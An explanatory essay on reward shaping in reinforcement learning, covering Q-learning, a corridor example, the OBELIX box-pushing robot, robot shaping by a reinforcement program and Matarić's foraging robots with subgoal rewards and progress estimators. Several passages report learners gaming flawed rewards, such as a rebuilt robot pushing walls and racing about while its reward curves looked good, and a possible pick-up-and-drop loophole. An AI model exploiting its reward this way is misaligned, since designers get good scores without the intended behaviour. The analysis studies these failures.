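# Reward shaping by progress estimators, heterogeneous rewards and task decomposition, and the prior knowledge it needs

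## Why designers add rewards before the goal is reached

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most total reward, where each reward is a number it receives after acting. The reward for finishing a task often comes too rarely to learn from, so designers add extra rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) describes this as adding rewards for progress toward a good solution to the "natural" reward that nearly every problem has, such as a win in a game or a profit in finance. Deciding what counts as progress takes prior knowledge, which is whatever the designer builds in before learning starts, as opposed to what the learner discovers.

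### The learner and its table of values

At each step the learner, which may be a robot or a game-playing program, observes the current state, meaning a description of the situation it is in, and picks an action. The world moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the learner takes in each state. A good policy does not chase the next reward alone. It maximises the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

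return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step is worth about 0.39 at the start. The value function of a policy gives the average return the learner would get by starting in each state and following that policy.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to find a good policy. The learner keeps a table with one number, Q(x, a), for every pair of a state x and an action a. The number is its current estimate of the return from taking a in x and choosing as well as possible ever after. In each round, as Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set it out, the learner observes state x, takes action a, observes the next state y, receives reward r, and then changes a single entry:

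Q(x, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(x, a) + α·[ r + γ·max_b Q(y, b) ]

The square bracket holds the new evidence, which is the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted value of the new state y. The learner takes the value of y to be the highest entry among all actions b available there. The learning factor α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves toward the new evidence. At 0 the entry doesn't change, and at 1 the new evidence replaces it. This is the one-step form of the method, since the learner updates each entry using only the state directly after it.

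Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, α shrinks at a suitable rate, and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. They also argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions. The method is attractive because the learner needs no map of the world, but the theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes. Matarić (1994), in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, a doctoral thesis on groups of mobile robots, estimated that learning takes hundreds of thousands of trials in practice for states of up to ten bits, or only about a thousand different states. A simulation can run that many trials, but running them on a battery-powered robot is much harder.

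### A corridor with one reward at the end

A sparse reward arrives only at rare events, typically when the learner completes the task. It causes trouble even in a very simple task, such as moving along a corridor of N cells, numbered from 0 at the closed end, with the goal just beyond the last cell. The learner starts in cell 0, where it can only move forward. In every other cell it can move forward or back. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

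At first every entry in the table is zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer either direction. If it chooses between them at random with equal probability, it needs N² moves on average to reach the goal, which is 100 for ten cells and 10,000 for a hundred. This total is the sum of the average number of moves it takes to get from each cell to the next for the first time. From cell 0 it takes one move. From any later cell, the learner steps back half the time and must return before it can try again, so it needs two more moves on average than it did from the cell before. The averages are therefore 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the first N odd numbers add up to N².

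The learner learns nothing while it wanders, because every update combines only zeros. When it first reaches the goal, only the entry for "forward" in the last cell changes, rising to 0.5 with α = 0.5. If the learner then walks directly to the goal each time, the cell before that gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23, on the second success, and the next cell back gets about 0.10 on the third. Nonzero values spread back toward the start one cell per success, and each newly reached cell gets a smaller first value.

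If the learner always takes the action with the higher entry and chooses between equal entries with equal probability, it must wander repeatedly through the part of the corridor that still has no values until the values reach back to cell 1. On average, it makes 420 moves in a ten-cell corridor, and 343,200 in a hundred-cell one, before it walks straight to the goal.

The corridor is an easy case because a wrong move sets the learner back only one cell. If every wrong move sent the learner back to the start, the average wait for the first reward would be 2^(N+1) − 2 moves. That is 2,046 moves for ten cells and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred, so an unguided learner would in effect never receive a reward.

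The problem underlying this slow spread of values is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. Matarić traces the first statement of the problem to Arthur Samuel, whose 1959 checkers program learned to reward moves that eventually led to a triple jump. Credit assignment is easier in the corridor than in most tasks because every forward move there helps. In most tasks, a successful attempt also includes useless and harmful moves, which receive credit too until the learner has made enough further attempts to distinguish them from the useful ones.

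Some algorithms help with part of this by passing the reward back along many steps of the path at once, so the agent can learn about the whole corridor from a single success. But they don't shorten the wait for the first success, because until then there is no reward to pass back.

If the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step nearer to the goal and −1 for every step away from it, the learner gets useful feedback from its first move in any cell. A step forward raises the entry for "forward" above zero, while a step back lowers the entry for "back" below zero, so the learner goes forward next time. On average, it wastes two steps in every second cell, one going back and one returning.

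| Average number of moves | 10 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Until the first reward, goal reward only | 100 | 10,000 |
| Until the learner walks straight to the goal, goal reward only | 420 | 343,200 |
| Until the learner walks straight to the goal, with pay for each step nearer | 19 | 199 |

This gain depends on the designer knowing where the goal lies. In the corridor, that knowledge is enough to write the rule "always go forward", so reinforcement learning is unnecessary. In real problems, the designer knows something about the direction of success but not enough to write down the solution.

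Matarić distinguishes two ways to speed up learning, building in more information and providing more reinforcement, and rewarding each step does both. She argues that rewarding the learner only at a single goal usually makes learning prohibitively difficult, though she grants that it avoids biasing what the learner finds. She adds that most tasks for physical robots, unlike mazes, provide some estimate of progress along the way, even if it is intermittent, inconsistent and occasionally wrong. This is a roboticist's judgement about her own kind of task, not a measurement, and the later cases bear on how far it holds elsewhere.

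### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for teaching an animal something it would never do on its own by rewarding successive approximations to it. When he and his colleagues wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl, waiting for it to swipe at the ball didn't work. So they rewarded anything that slightly resembled a swipe, at first perhaps just a look at the ball, and then only movements that were closer and closer to a swipe.

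Selfridge, Sutton and Barto applied shaping to the problem of balancing a pole in 1985, and Gullapalli and Barto (1992) proposed it as a general way to speed up reinforcement learning, still in something close to Skinner's sense. The meaning of the term later changed. In *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Laud and DeJong (2002) describe shaping as a positive or negative "artificial increment" to the task's own rewards, and say its purpose is to bring the designer's prior beliefs about the final policy into an ordinary learning system. Most papers now use "reward shaping" in this sense.

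The two practices are easy to run together, but they differ in what happens to the early rewards. Skinner's trainer moves the standard. A look at the ball earns grain on the first day and nothing later on, and by the end only the finished performance pays. In the corridor, such a trainer might pay for reaching cell 3, then only for reaching cell 6, and finally only for the goal. A designer who adds a reward term leaves the task as it was and lays a second payment over it, from the first attempt to the last unless someone takes it away. The learner then maximises the sum of the two, and the policy that is best for the sum need not be the one that is best for the task. (Not every added term stays fixed: Laud and DeJong compared a fixed one with one that takes its form from the learner's early experience, on a simulated two-legged walker, because they held that some prior knowledge does not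 fit into a fixed function.)

### What the designer has to know

Throughout the field's history, designers have repeatedly used three methods to give reward before the goal is reached. A heterogeneous reward function adds up separate rewards, one for each kind of event, such as reaching a subgoal or making a mistake. A progress estimator rewards the learner for moving toward a particular goal and punishes it for moving away, while it is acting. Hierarchical task decomposition splits the task into subtasks, each with its own start and end conditions and often its own reward.

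In the corridor, heterogeneous rewards would add a bonus at the halfway cell, a progress estimator would reward each step toward the goal, and task decomposition would split the corridor into two shorter ones that the learner masters separately. Matarić named the first two methods and tested them on four foraging robots. A designer needs to answer the same five questions to use any of the three.

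- What counts as an advance? In a straight corridor, distance to the goal will do. Fold the corridor into a hairpin, so that start and goal lie side by side with a wall between them, and a designer who measures distance in a straight line will punish every correct move in the first half.
- When does the reward apply? Going home is progress for a robot that is carrying something and a waste of time for one that is not. The situations in which an intermediate reward applies are its activation condition, and choosing them takes knowledge of the task. A learner can also reach a goal by luck while doing something quite unsuitable, and be rewarded for it. Matarić says that the only way to eliminate such fortuitous rewards is to know beforehand which parts of the context matter.
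- How can the learner sense it? A subgoal can earn a reward only if something detects that the learner has reached it. The corridor comes with numbered cells, but a robot has to make do with its instruments, and Matarić notes that the accuracy of an ultrasound sensor depends on the angle at which the beam meets a surface and on what the surface is made of.
- How much does it pay? Drop the deduction for stepping back in the corridor, and with γ = 0.9 a learner in the last cell can collect about 4.7 by pacing to and fro for ever, against 2 for finishing. The rule for when an added reward is safe came only in 1999, after a simulated bicycle had made the danger plain.
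- When should the learner stop pursuing it? Many robot learners choose among behaviours, which are ready-made control routines such as going home or following a wall. Any of them might pay off if it ran a little longer, so the learner has no reason of its own to break one off. The designer has to say how long a lack of progress is too long, or when a subtask is over.

In the corridor, the designer needed only a few of these answers, and they were obvious. On a real robot, the designer has to guess each one separately, without having fully explored the world either. A wrong guess slows the learner down and also teaches it the wrong behavior, because it learns to do whatever increases its reward.

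Adding rewards before the goal is reached conflicts with the reason for using reinforcement learning, which is that the designer specifies only the goal and the learner works out how to reach it. These earlier rewards partly decide the route in advance. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Rewarding it only for winning rules out that failure, but the program may then play for a very long time before its first win.

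## A box-pushing robot taught one behaviour at a time

OBELIX was a small mobile robot that learned to push empty cartons around a cluttered laboratory. Mahadevan and Connell of IBM described it in *Automatic Programming of Behavior-Based Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (1991). They first tried a single learner with a single reward for pushing, but it failed. They then split the job into three behaviours (finding a box, pushing it and getting unstuck) and gave each its own reward, an early and simple case of hierarchical task decomposition. The robot learned what to do within each behaviour, while the designers fixed in advance when each one would run.

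They wanted to save the designer work. Writing a behaviour by hand takes a deep understanding of how a particular robot interacts with its surroundings, and they argued that a reward function is often much easier to write than the program.

### What the robot could sense and do

The robot stood on a round, three-wheeled base 12 inches across. It could take five actions, which were moving forward and turning in place by 22 or 45 degrees to the left or right. Eight sonar units, four facing forward and two on each side, measured distances of up to about 35 feet, but Mahadevan and Connell reduced each unit's reading to two bits. The NEAR bit was on if something was 9 to 18 inches away, and the FAR bit was on if something was 18 to 30 inches away. An infra-red detector turned on a BUMP bit when an object was right against the front of the robot. A STUCK bit came on when the drive motor drew more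 current than a set threshold, which happened when the robot pushed against something that would not move.

That makes 18 bits, which give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible states. With five actions, a full Q-learning table has about 1.3 million entries. A learning run lasted 2,000 steps, so even if every step had updated a different entry, the robot would have updated only one entry in 655.

Mahadevan and Connell therefore applied each update to similar states too, and they tried two ways of deciding which states were similar. The first used a weighted Hamming distance. It merged neighbouring sonar bits, which left 9 bits, and then compared two states bit by bit. Each bit that differed added 5 to the distance if it was BUMP or STUCK, 2 if it was a NEAR bit and 1 otherwise. Two states shared an update if the distance between them was 2 or less. States that differed only in one NEAR bit could therefore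 share an update, but an update made in contact with an object never carried over to a state without contact.

The second way, statistical clustering, grouped states for each action by how often each bit was on and how similar their Q values were. The value of an action in a new state was an average over the groups that state resembled. Clustering did not need to store every state, but someone had to tune several thresholds to keep the groups meaningful. Both methods worked directly on the sensor bits. Konidaris, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, later cited OBELIX as an example of the scaling problems this causes.

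### Three rewards and an order of priority

The controller followed the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced in 1986. In this design a robot has a stack of modules, each connecting the sensors to the motors to produce one behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. When two modules give different commands, the one with higher priority overrides the other. A designer can add a new module on top without rewriting those below.

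OBELIX had three modules. Each had an applicability predicate, which is a test that determines when the module may take control.

| Module, highest priority first | When it applies | Reward | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting unstuck | While the robot is stuck, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for getting free and going forward again | −3 for staying stuck |
| Pushing | While the robot is pushing a box, and for 5 steps after it loses contact | +1 for going forward and staying in contact | −3 for losing contact |
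| Finding | Always | +3 for going forward with an object NEAR in front | −1 when nothing is NEAR in front |

Hayes (2007) describes each step in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture course at Edinburgh. The program checks which modules apply and picks one by priority order. That module chooses an action, receives its own reward and updates its own table. Each of the three modules runs its own copy of Q-learning, and only the one in control learns from a step. It takes the action with the highest value in 90% of steps and acts at random in the rest, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

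While the robot crosses empty floor, the finding module is in control and loses 1 point at every step. Once an object is within 18 inches of the robot's front, a step forward earns 3 points. When the robot touches the box, the pushing module takes over and earns 1 point for each step it keeps the box moving. Boxes rotate unless the force passes through their centre of drag, so this module has to learn to turn whenever the box slips to one side. If the box reaches a wall, the motor current rises and the module for getting unstuck takes control. It loses 3 points at every step until the robot has turned away.

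All three modules got feedback within a few steps of starting, whereas the single learner had to find a box by chance and push it before it got any.

### How the predicates decide what the robot can learn

An applicability predicate determines when a behaviour and its reward are active. Mahadevan and Connell gave the robot all three predicates and the priority order before learning began, and learning could not change them. Each choice relied on knowledge of box pushing, and a wrong one would have made part of the task impossible.

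The priority order is the clearest example of this. A robot pressed against a wall has its BUMP bit on and can keep choosing to go forward, which is very nearly the condition for the pushing module's reward. If pushing had ranked above getting unstuck, the robot could have collected 1 point a step for pushing against the wall. At γ = 0.9, the value Hayes gives, an endless run of such points has a discounted total of 10, while turning away brings an immediate penalty of 3. The module for getting unstuck would never have practised, because the pushing module would have held control whenever there was contact. Mahadevan and Connell's single learner had no priority order, so they put the same knowledge into its reward, which gave 1 point for going forward in contact only if the robot was not stuck afterwards.

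The five extra steps matter just as much. Mahadevan and Connell saw that if the pushing module applied only while the robot was touching the box, it would stop controlling the robot as soon as the robot made a mistake, with no chance to correct it. The robot could have learned to avoid losing the box, but not how to get it back. The extra steps also help the module that gets the robot unstuck, which is rewarded only when the robot goes forward again. Without them, a turn that relieved the motor could have ended the module's control before the robot tried to go forward.

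These steps also give the robot a short memory. The sensors may give the same reading just after the robot has lost a box as they do on open floor, but the robot should turn back towards the box only in the first case. Researchers call this perceptual aliasing. Mahadevan and Connell (1991), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, named two obstacles to robot learning, infrequent rewards and the difficulty of recording what has just happened, and used the predicates to get round the second. The designers still had to choose how long this memory lasted. If it lasted much too long, the pushing module would keep control far from any box, where it could learn nothing useful from its reward.

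Even the threshold for the STUCK bit depends on an assumption about how much boxes resist being pushed. If the designers had set it too low, the drag of an ordinary box would have turned the bit on. The top module would then have taken over during every push and learned to turn away from the box.

The finding module's reward was limited by what the designers knew. It applies to any object within range, including walls, because the designers had no reliable way to tell a box from a wall by sonar. The robot could tell which it had found only by pushing it.

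### What the experiments measured

The first experiment compared four controllers on each behaviour: the two learning methods, a program the designers wrote by hand, and one that chose actions at random. The measure was a module's average reward per step since the start of the run, counting only the steps when it was in control.

At finding boxes, both learners improved steadily over the 2,000 steps and ended well above the random robot but below the hand-written program. With clustering, the final average was 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 3, which is 29% of the way from worst to best. Given the three possible rewards, at most 29% of the module's steps earned the +3. The average includes the clumsy early steps, so it understates how well the robot did by the end.

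Mahadevan and Connell found that the learners came close to the hand-written program or beat it on all three behaviours. The random robot did much worse, except at getting unstuck. They explained that random thrashing frees a stuck robot very quickly. For that behaviour, then, most of the useful knowledge was in the predicate that detected when the robot was stuck, and learning could add little.

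The second experiment tested the split into separate behaviours by comparing it with a single learner. This learner had one module that was always active, and it received a reward of 1 for pushing a box and 0 for everything else. Mahadevan and Connell counted the steps each robot spent pushing a box.

| Steps spent pushing, out of 2,000 | Single learner | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 35 | 72 |
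| Weighted Hamming distance | 27 | 65 |

They concluded that the split was better by at least a factor of two. But even the best robot spent under 4% of its run pushing, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes with sonar. They also gave only one count for each combination and no indication of how much it would vary from run to run.

It is also hard to say what caused the improvement. The split robot received rewards more often than the single learner. It was punished for mistakes, it had a short memory, and it followed an order of priority that the single learner would have had to discover. Any of these might account for a good part of the difference. One useful comparison would have been a single learner that received all three rewards added together, since this would have separated the effect of more frequent reward from the effect of the modules. Mahadevan and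 Connell did not run it, though they acknowledged that they had tested only two designs and planned to try intermediate ones. (Matarić later gave her foraging robots a sum of subgoal rewards of this kind.)

### Good scores with bad behaviour

In 1996 John Hoar, a master's student at Edinburgh, rebuilt the system on another robot, Asterix. Its learning curves rose as they should, but Hayes reports that the robot did not always behave well even when the curve was good. It pushed walls instead of boxes, moved away from boxes after finding them, or raced around as fast as it could. She blames the difficulty of designing a good reward function and warns that a learner will always exploit any flaw in it.

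The split into modules may have contributed to one of these failures, in which the robot finds boxes and then leaves them. Each module in the OBELIX design learns to maximise its own reward, and no credit passes between modules. When the robot touches a box, the finding module loses control and stops receiving reward, and its table does not reflect the reward that the pushing module is about to receive. The finding module could therefore get more reward by keeping the robot near boxes than by making contact with them. Hayes does not give this explanation.

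Hoar, Wyatt and Hayes (1997), in *Multiple Evaluation Techniques for Robot Learning*, concluded that researchers need external measures of a robot's performance as well as internal ones. An internal measure is one the learner works with, such as its total reward. The first OBELIX experiment is weak evidence by that standard, because it scored each behaviour by the reward the robot was learning to maximise. The count of pushing steps is closer to an external measure, and it gave the less impressive result.

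### Could a program find the solution with less help?

John Koza and James Rice objected in 1992 that little about this was automatic, because the computational demands of reinforcement learning had forced the designers of OBELIX to supply a great deal of human knowledge. They proposed genetic programming instead, which starts with a population of random programs, favours those that perform best and recombines parts of them over many generations. They used it to produce a program that moved a box from the middle of an irregularly shaped room to a wall, and claimed that the method came much closer to telling a computer what to do without telling it how.

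OBELIX did need a lot of preparation. Before the robot took its first step, Mahadevan and Connell had:

- divided the task into three behaviours
- written a separate reward for each
- decided when each behaviour applied and how long it should keep control afterwards
- ranked the behaviours
- reduced the sonar distances to 16 bits, and then merged some of these for one of the two methods
- chosen how much each bit should count when comparing states, or tuned the thresholds for clustering.

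Koza and Rice's method evolves a whole program and scores it on the whole task, so the designer does not have to define separate modules, give each its own reward, or rank them. If the evolved program divides the task into parts, that division comes from the search, not the designer.

But Koza and Rice had to supply other things, including the functions from which evolution could build programs. One of these functions branched on whether the robot had bumped into something, and another on whether it was stuck. Mahadevan and Connell had used the same two distinctions to decide which module should run. The human still picked out the important events, although evolution had to find the robot's responses to them.

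They also wrote the fitness measure, which scored each program by how far the box still was from the nearest wall at the end of its trials. A program that moved the box a short way scored better than one that never touched it. Because the score grades partial success, it is much more informative than the single OBELIX learner's reward, even though it arrives only at the end. Computing it requires the positions of the box and the walls, which a simulator can provide but OBELIX's sensors couldn't.

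The simulator was the largest contribution of prior knowledge. Someone had to write down how a box moves and rotates when a robot pushes it off centre, which OBELIX had to learn by pushing real boxes. Genetic programming also has to test a whole population in every generation, which is far easier in simulation than on a robot limited to 2,000 steps.

Koza and Rice compared their results with the published account of OBELIX, so the two methods were never tested on the same robot in the same room. Their criticism of OBELIX is sound, since its designers had settled much of the solution in advance. Their claim that genetic programming needs much less human knowledge is harder to accept, because they had built a good part of that knowledge into the simulator and the scoring. Hayes, who taught OBELIX as an example of how to set up a learning problem, concedes that reinforcement learning also relies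 on this kind of knowledge. In her account, the robot gets a sketch of a plan and fills in the details, and most of the effort goes into preparing the problem so that learning can work at all.

### A training program that judges every action

Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti (1994) made the human's role explicit in *Robot shaping*, where they used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards a behaviour the designer had defined beforehand. Their learner, Alecsys, was a classifier system, a collection of if-then rules that gain or lose strength according to the rewards that follow their use. A genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the successful ones.

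The rewards came from a separate piece of code, the reinforcement program, which evaluates each of the robot's actions as it happens. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Dorigo and Colombetti's 1998 book, writes that the program alternately punishes and rewards the robot, and he considers a good one key to successful learning.

To train a robot to approach a light, for example, the reinforcement program has to determine whether the last move brought the robot closer. It needs either the positions of the robot and the light or sensor readings accurate enough to replace them. It also needs a rule for what counts as a good move when an obstacle blocks the direct route, as in the hairpin corridor.

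*Incremental Robot Shaping*, a paper that builds on this work, defends the approach by arguing that a single number rating the robot's behaviour is relatively easy to produce, whereas supervised learning needs a teacher to supply step-by-step corrections. The contrast is fair, because a judge can recognise a good move without being able to work out the best one. But the difference shrinks when the robot has only a few actions and the judge rates every one of them, because the judge's knowledge would then be enough to choose the moves directly, as in the straight corridor. Learning is still useful if the judge has information that the robot will not have later, such as an overhead view of the room, because the robot then has to learn to act well using only its own sensors.

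Caironi and Dorigo (1997) studied Q-learning with a trainer's immediate rewards added to the delayed reward for reaching the goal. They hypothesised that this can make learning much faster, provided the trainer can judge how far an action prepares the way for the goal. Such an action may bring no visible progress, so the trainer has to know something about how the rest of the task will go.

Dorigo and Colombetti also split complex tasks into layers. In Behavior Analysis and Training, the design method in their book, the designer specifies the basic behaviours and how they relate to one another before training starts. In a layered controller, the lower modules learned the basic behaviours first. The trainer then froze those modules, and a higher module learned to coordinate them, for instance by choosing between following a light and escaping from a threat.

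OBELIX learned its behaviours, but its designers fixed their order of priority. The robot Pattie Maes and Brooks used in 1990 had ready-made behaviours and learned when to use each one. Dorigo and Colombetti's robots learned both the behaviours and when to use them. The designer still had to know the right order, because the reinforcement program had to check whether the higher module had chosen correctly. If escaping should come before following a light, the designer expressed that through rewards instead of a fixed ranking.

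In their 1994 experiments, Dorigo and Colombetti compared single-module controllers, controllers with several modules side by side, and hierarchical controllers. They got the best results when both the controller and the order of training matched the structure of the behaviour they wanted. This supports splitting a task into parts, as the OBELIX results did, but a designer has to understand the structure of the task before choosing a controller to match it.

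Tasks with several stages caused further problems. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) pointed out that a robot which responds only to its current sensor readings cannot learn a true sequence, in which the right action also depends on what has already happened. OBELIX's five extra steps were a small, hand-built remedy for this. Colombetti and Dorigo found that the trainer can also lack information. If a robot should visit one place and then another, someone watching it turn towards the second place may not be able to tell whether it has moved on too early or has correctly begun the next stage. One of their solutions was to have the robot signal its internal state to the trainer, so that the reinforcement program could judge each move by the stage the robot was in.

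## How four foraging robots were rewarded for subgoals and for progress

Matarić had up to four mobile robots learn to collect pucks (small discs) from a pile and carry them to a home region in the same enclosure. Each robot computed its own rewards from its sensors and radio, whereas a separate training program judged the actions of Dorigo and Colombetti's robots. Some rewards were for reaching a subgoal, such as picking up a puck, and others were for making progress toward one. Robots that received both kinds learned the most.

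Each robot had a wheeled base, a gripper, bump sensors, and infra-red sensors to detect obstacles. It worked out its position from ultrasound pulses sent by two fixed beacons, and it broadcast a short radio message once a second so that the others could tell when it was close. An internal clock divided each run into days and shorter nights. The robots were meant to gather pucks by day and go home and rest at night. They didn't need rest, but Matarić added it to give them one more behaviour to learn about and to include an event that came from inside the robot. The enclosure was small, so the robots often got in one another's way.

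### Conditions and behaviours in place of states and actions

An ordinary Q-learning table would have been far too large, because each robot's state includes its position, wheel speeds, infra-red readings and the radio messages it has received. Single motor actions were also a poor unit for learning, because the effect of a small turn on a real floor is too unpredictable for the robot to learn much from it. The situation also changes when the robot does nothing, because other robots drive up to it and push the pucks around.

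Matarić therefore replaced actions with behaviours. The robot chose between four of them, all written in advance:

- Safe-wandering drives forward with occasional random turns, and steers away from anything close.
- Homing turns the robot towards home and drives it there.
- Dispersion moves it away from the average position of the robots around it.
- Resting keeps it where it is.

She replaced states with conditions, which she defined as the parts of the state that are necessary and sufficient for activating a particular behaviour. Following a wall, for example, requires a wall within sensor range but doesn't depend on what the robot is carrying or its exact coordinates. For the four foraging behaviours, she used four yes-or-no conditions, which were whether the robot is carrying a puck, whether it is at home, whether another robot is near, and whether it is night.

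The answers can combine in 16 ways, and the robot can choose from four behaviours in each case, so it has to learn 16 × 4 = 64 values. A full table for OBELIX, the box-pushing robot, would have had about 1.3 million values.

Matarić recognised that a designer who discards states may discard useful ones, leaving the robot unable to learn any strategy that depends on them. For instance, none of the four questions covers how long the robot has been searching, so it could never learn to search differently after several fruitless minutes.

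Three reflexes were not part of the table. The robot closed its gripper as soon as it detected a puck between its fingers, released the puck as soon as it reached home, and turned away whenever it came too close to an obstacle. Matarić called these reflexes instinctive and gave practical reasons for not having the robots learn them. A robot that learns about walls by hitting them may break. Gripping a puck takes a fast and accurate movement, so the robot would have to learn how to make that movement, whereas the table was for learning when to do something.

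### Five events that change the score

A robot like this has several goals at once. Matarić's two-page summary *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996) argues that it is simpler to reward each goal separately than to combine them into one measure. Her heterogeneous reward function for foraging, R_E, covers five events.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot picks up a puck | Positive |
| It drops a puck at home | Positive |
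| It is at home when the night ends | Positive |
| It drops a puck anywhere else | Negative |
| It is anywhere else when the night ends | Negative |

At all other times the function gives 0. If two events happen at the same moment, the robot receives the sum of their rewards.

The reward for an event goes only to the table entry for the current behaviour and condition. When a robot finds a puck while wandering, the entry for wandering without a puck therefore gets the reward. If only deliveries earned a reward, this entry would never receive anything, because the robot is in a different condition by the time it delivers the puck.

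The rule works less well at night. A robot that drives home at dusk and rests there gets its reward at dawn, so the rule credits resting at home and gives nothing to the homing behaviour that brought the robot back. Homing can still end up with the highest value for a robot outside at night, but only because the other behaviours lose points whenever they leave the robot outside until dawn.

Rewarding subgoals can also create loopholes. A robot that picked up pucks already at home and dropped them again would earn two rewards each time without bringing in anything new. In the foraging program that Matarić had earlier written by hand, a robot at home ignored the pucks it sensed there.

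### Two progress estimators

Events reward the robot only when something has been achieved, and a trip across the enclosure can take a long time. Matarić therefore added two progress estimators. The intruder estimator, R_I, is active only while another robot is near:

R_I = m if the distance to the other robot has increased, n if it has not (m > 0, n < 0)

The homing estimator, R_H, is active only while the robot is carrying a puck:

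R_H = i if the robot is nearer to home, j if it is farther away, 0 if the distance has not changed (i > 0, j < 0)

The two formulas treat standing still differently. A robot loses points for staying put next to another robot, even if it is waiting for the other to leave, but not for pausing on the way home with a puck. A long enough pause on the way home will still end the behaviour.

The homing estimator's activation condition keeps a robot that should be searching from earning reward by going home. But an empty-handed robot also gets no reward for approaching home at night, when it should do so. Matarić could have added another activation condition to cover this case.

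At least one estimator is active in 12 of the 16 conditions. In the other four, the robot has no puck and no other robot is near, so no estimator is active while a robot searches undisturbed. A robot knows where home is and can tell whether it is getting closer, but Matarić had no similar measure of progress towards finding a puck, because a robot searching at random has no known location to measure its distance from.

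She also describes a cruder estimator for the trip home, which punishes a robot for staying near the pile once it has a puck. It would require less prior knowledge, because the designer would need to specify only where the pile is, not where home is. It would also give the robot less information about which behaviour is right, because moving away from the pile in any direction would avoid the punishment, whether or not it led home.

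In her 1996 summary, Matarić calls these estimators "partial internal critics". Each one is computed by the robot itself and estimates its progress towards a single goal. She compares them with the error signals engineers use to train controllers, which give both the direction and the size of a mistake, whereas an ordinary immediate reward gives only the sign. An estimator can come closer to an error signal if the reward depends on how much progress the robot has made. Matarić tried both graded and two-valued versions.

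### How the robot learns and chooses

The learning rule is much simpler than Q-learning. For each condition c and behaviour b, the robot adds up every reward it has received while running b in c:

A(c, b) = sum of all R(c, t) received so far

Here R(c, t) is the reward at time t, which combines the events and the two estimators:

R = u·R_E + v·R_I + w·R_H

The weights u, v and w are zero or more and add up to 1. All 64 values start at 50, the middle of their range. The rule has no discount factor and passes no value from one entry to another, so each entry depends only on what happened while its own behaviour was running. The robot therefore needs rewards that arrive promptly.

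Matarić found that changing the weights made learning neither faster nor more stable, which she attributed to the subgoals being independent. But the subgoals can conflict. Suppose a robot carrying a puck meets another robot between itself and home. If it backs away, it earns points for increasing its distance from the other robot and loses points for moving away from home. If it keeps going, it earns points for getting closer to home and loses points for approaching the other robot. If all rewards and punishments are the same size and the weights are equal, the points for either choice add up to 0. In the policy Matarić worked out by hand as the best one, the robot continues homing.

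A robot continues with its current behaviour until an event occurs. This may be a change outside, such as another robot coming near, or a change in the internal clock. It may also come from an estimator, when the robot has made no progress for a fixed period. The robot then takes three steps:

1. It adds the reward to the entry for the current condition and behaviour.
2. It stops the behaviour.
3. It chooses another one. If there is a behaviour it has never tried in the present condition, it tries that one. Otherwise it takes the behaviour with the highest value.

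Matarić did not add random choices like those of the OBELIX modules. With only four behaviours, a robot can soon try each one in any condition it meets often. If a behaviour stops working, punishments lower its value until another behaviour has a higher one.

### A lucky arrival at home

In Matarić's example, a robot carrying a puck is wandering when it turns to avoid something and happens to roll into the home region. The reward is fortuitous because it reinforces wandering, which is not a good way to get home.

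This example shows how the homing estimator works, using invented numbers and leaving out the weights. The pile is eight steps from home, it is daytime and no other robot is near. Delivering a puck earns 10 points. Each second, the robot moves at most one step and compares its distance from home with its distance a second earlier. The estimator adds 1 point if the robot is nearer, subtracts 1 if it is farther away, and ends the behaviour after three comparisons in a row without progress.

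On its first trip, the robot tries wandering and happens to reach home after ten steps that bring it nearer and two that take it farther away. On its second trip, it tries homing and drives straight home. Before the third trip, wandering and homing have the same value, and the robot still has to try dispersion and resting.

| Values while carrying a puck | Wandering, no estimator | Homing, no estimator | Wandering, with estimator | Homing, with estimator |
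|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After trip 1 (lucky wandering) | 60 | 50 | 68 | 50 |
| After trip 2 (homing) | 60 | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| After trip 3 | 70 | 60 | 67 | 87 |

The third trip goes very differently in the two cases. Without the estimator, the robot first stands still with its puck, because dispersion has nobody to move away from and resting involves no movement. Only another robot's approach or nightfall will end either behavior. Once the robot has tried both, it can choose by value, but it has to break a tie. If it picks wandering, it will keep wandering until it happens to reach home, perhaps minutes later, and the sum is the same however long that takes. The value of wandering then rises to 70, so the robot has no reason to try homing again.

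With the estimator, the robot gives up dispersion and resting after three seconds each. If it breaks the tie by choosing wandering, it might move two steps nearer home and then three steps farther away. That lowers wandering's value to 67 and ends the behaviour, with the robot nine steps from home. Homing is now the best choice, and it earns 9 points for the journey and 10 for the delivery, which raises its value to 87.

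The estimator did not correct the ranking on the first two trips. Each step away from home cancelled a step towards it, so every complete route from the pile earned 8 points for progress, however winding it was. A designer could separate the two behaviours sooner by penalising a step away by more than a step nearer earns. With a penalty of 2 points, wandering would have stood at 66 after the lucky trip, and homing at 68.

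Matarić says that an estimator reduces the effect of a lucky reward because the reward for approaching home is so consistent. The example supports this, but it also shows that the reduction depends heavily on a rule that stops a behaviour when it makes no progress. Without that rule, the robot could wander until it got home, collect the full 10 points for delivery and recover any points it had lost on the way.

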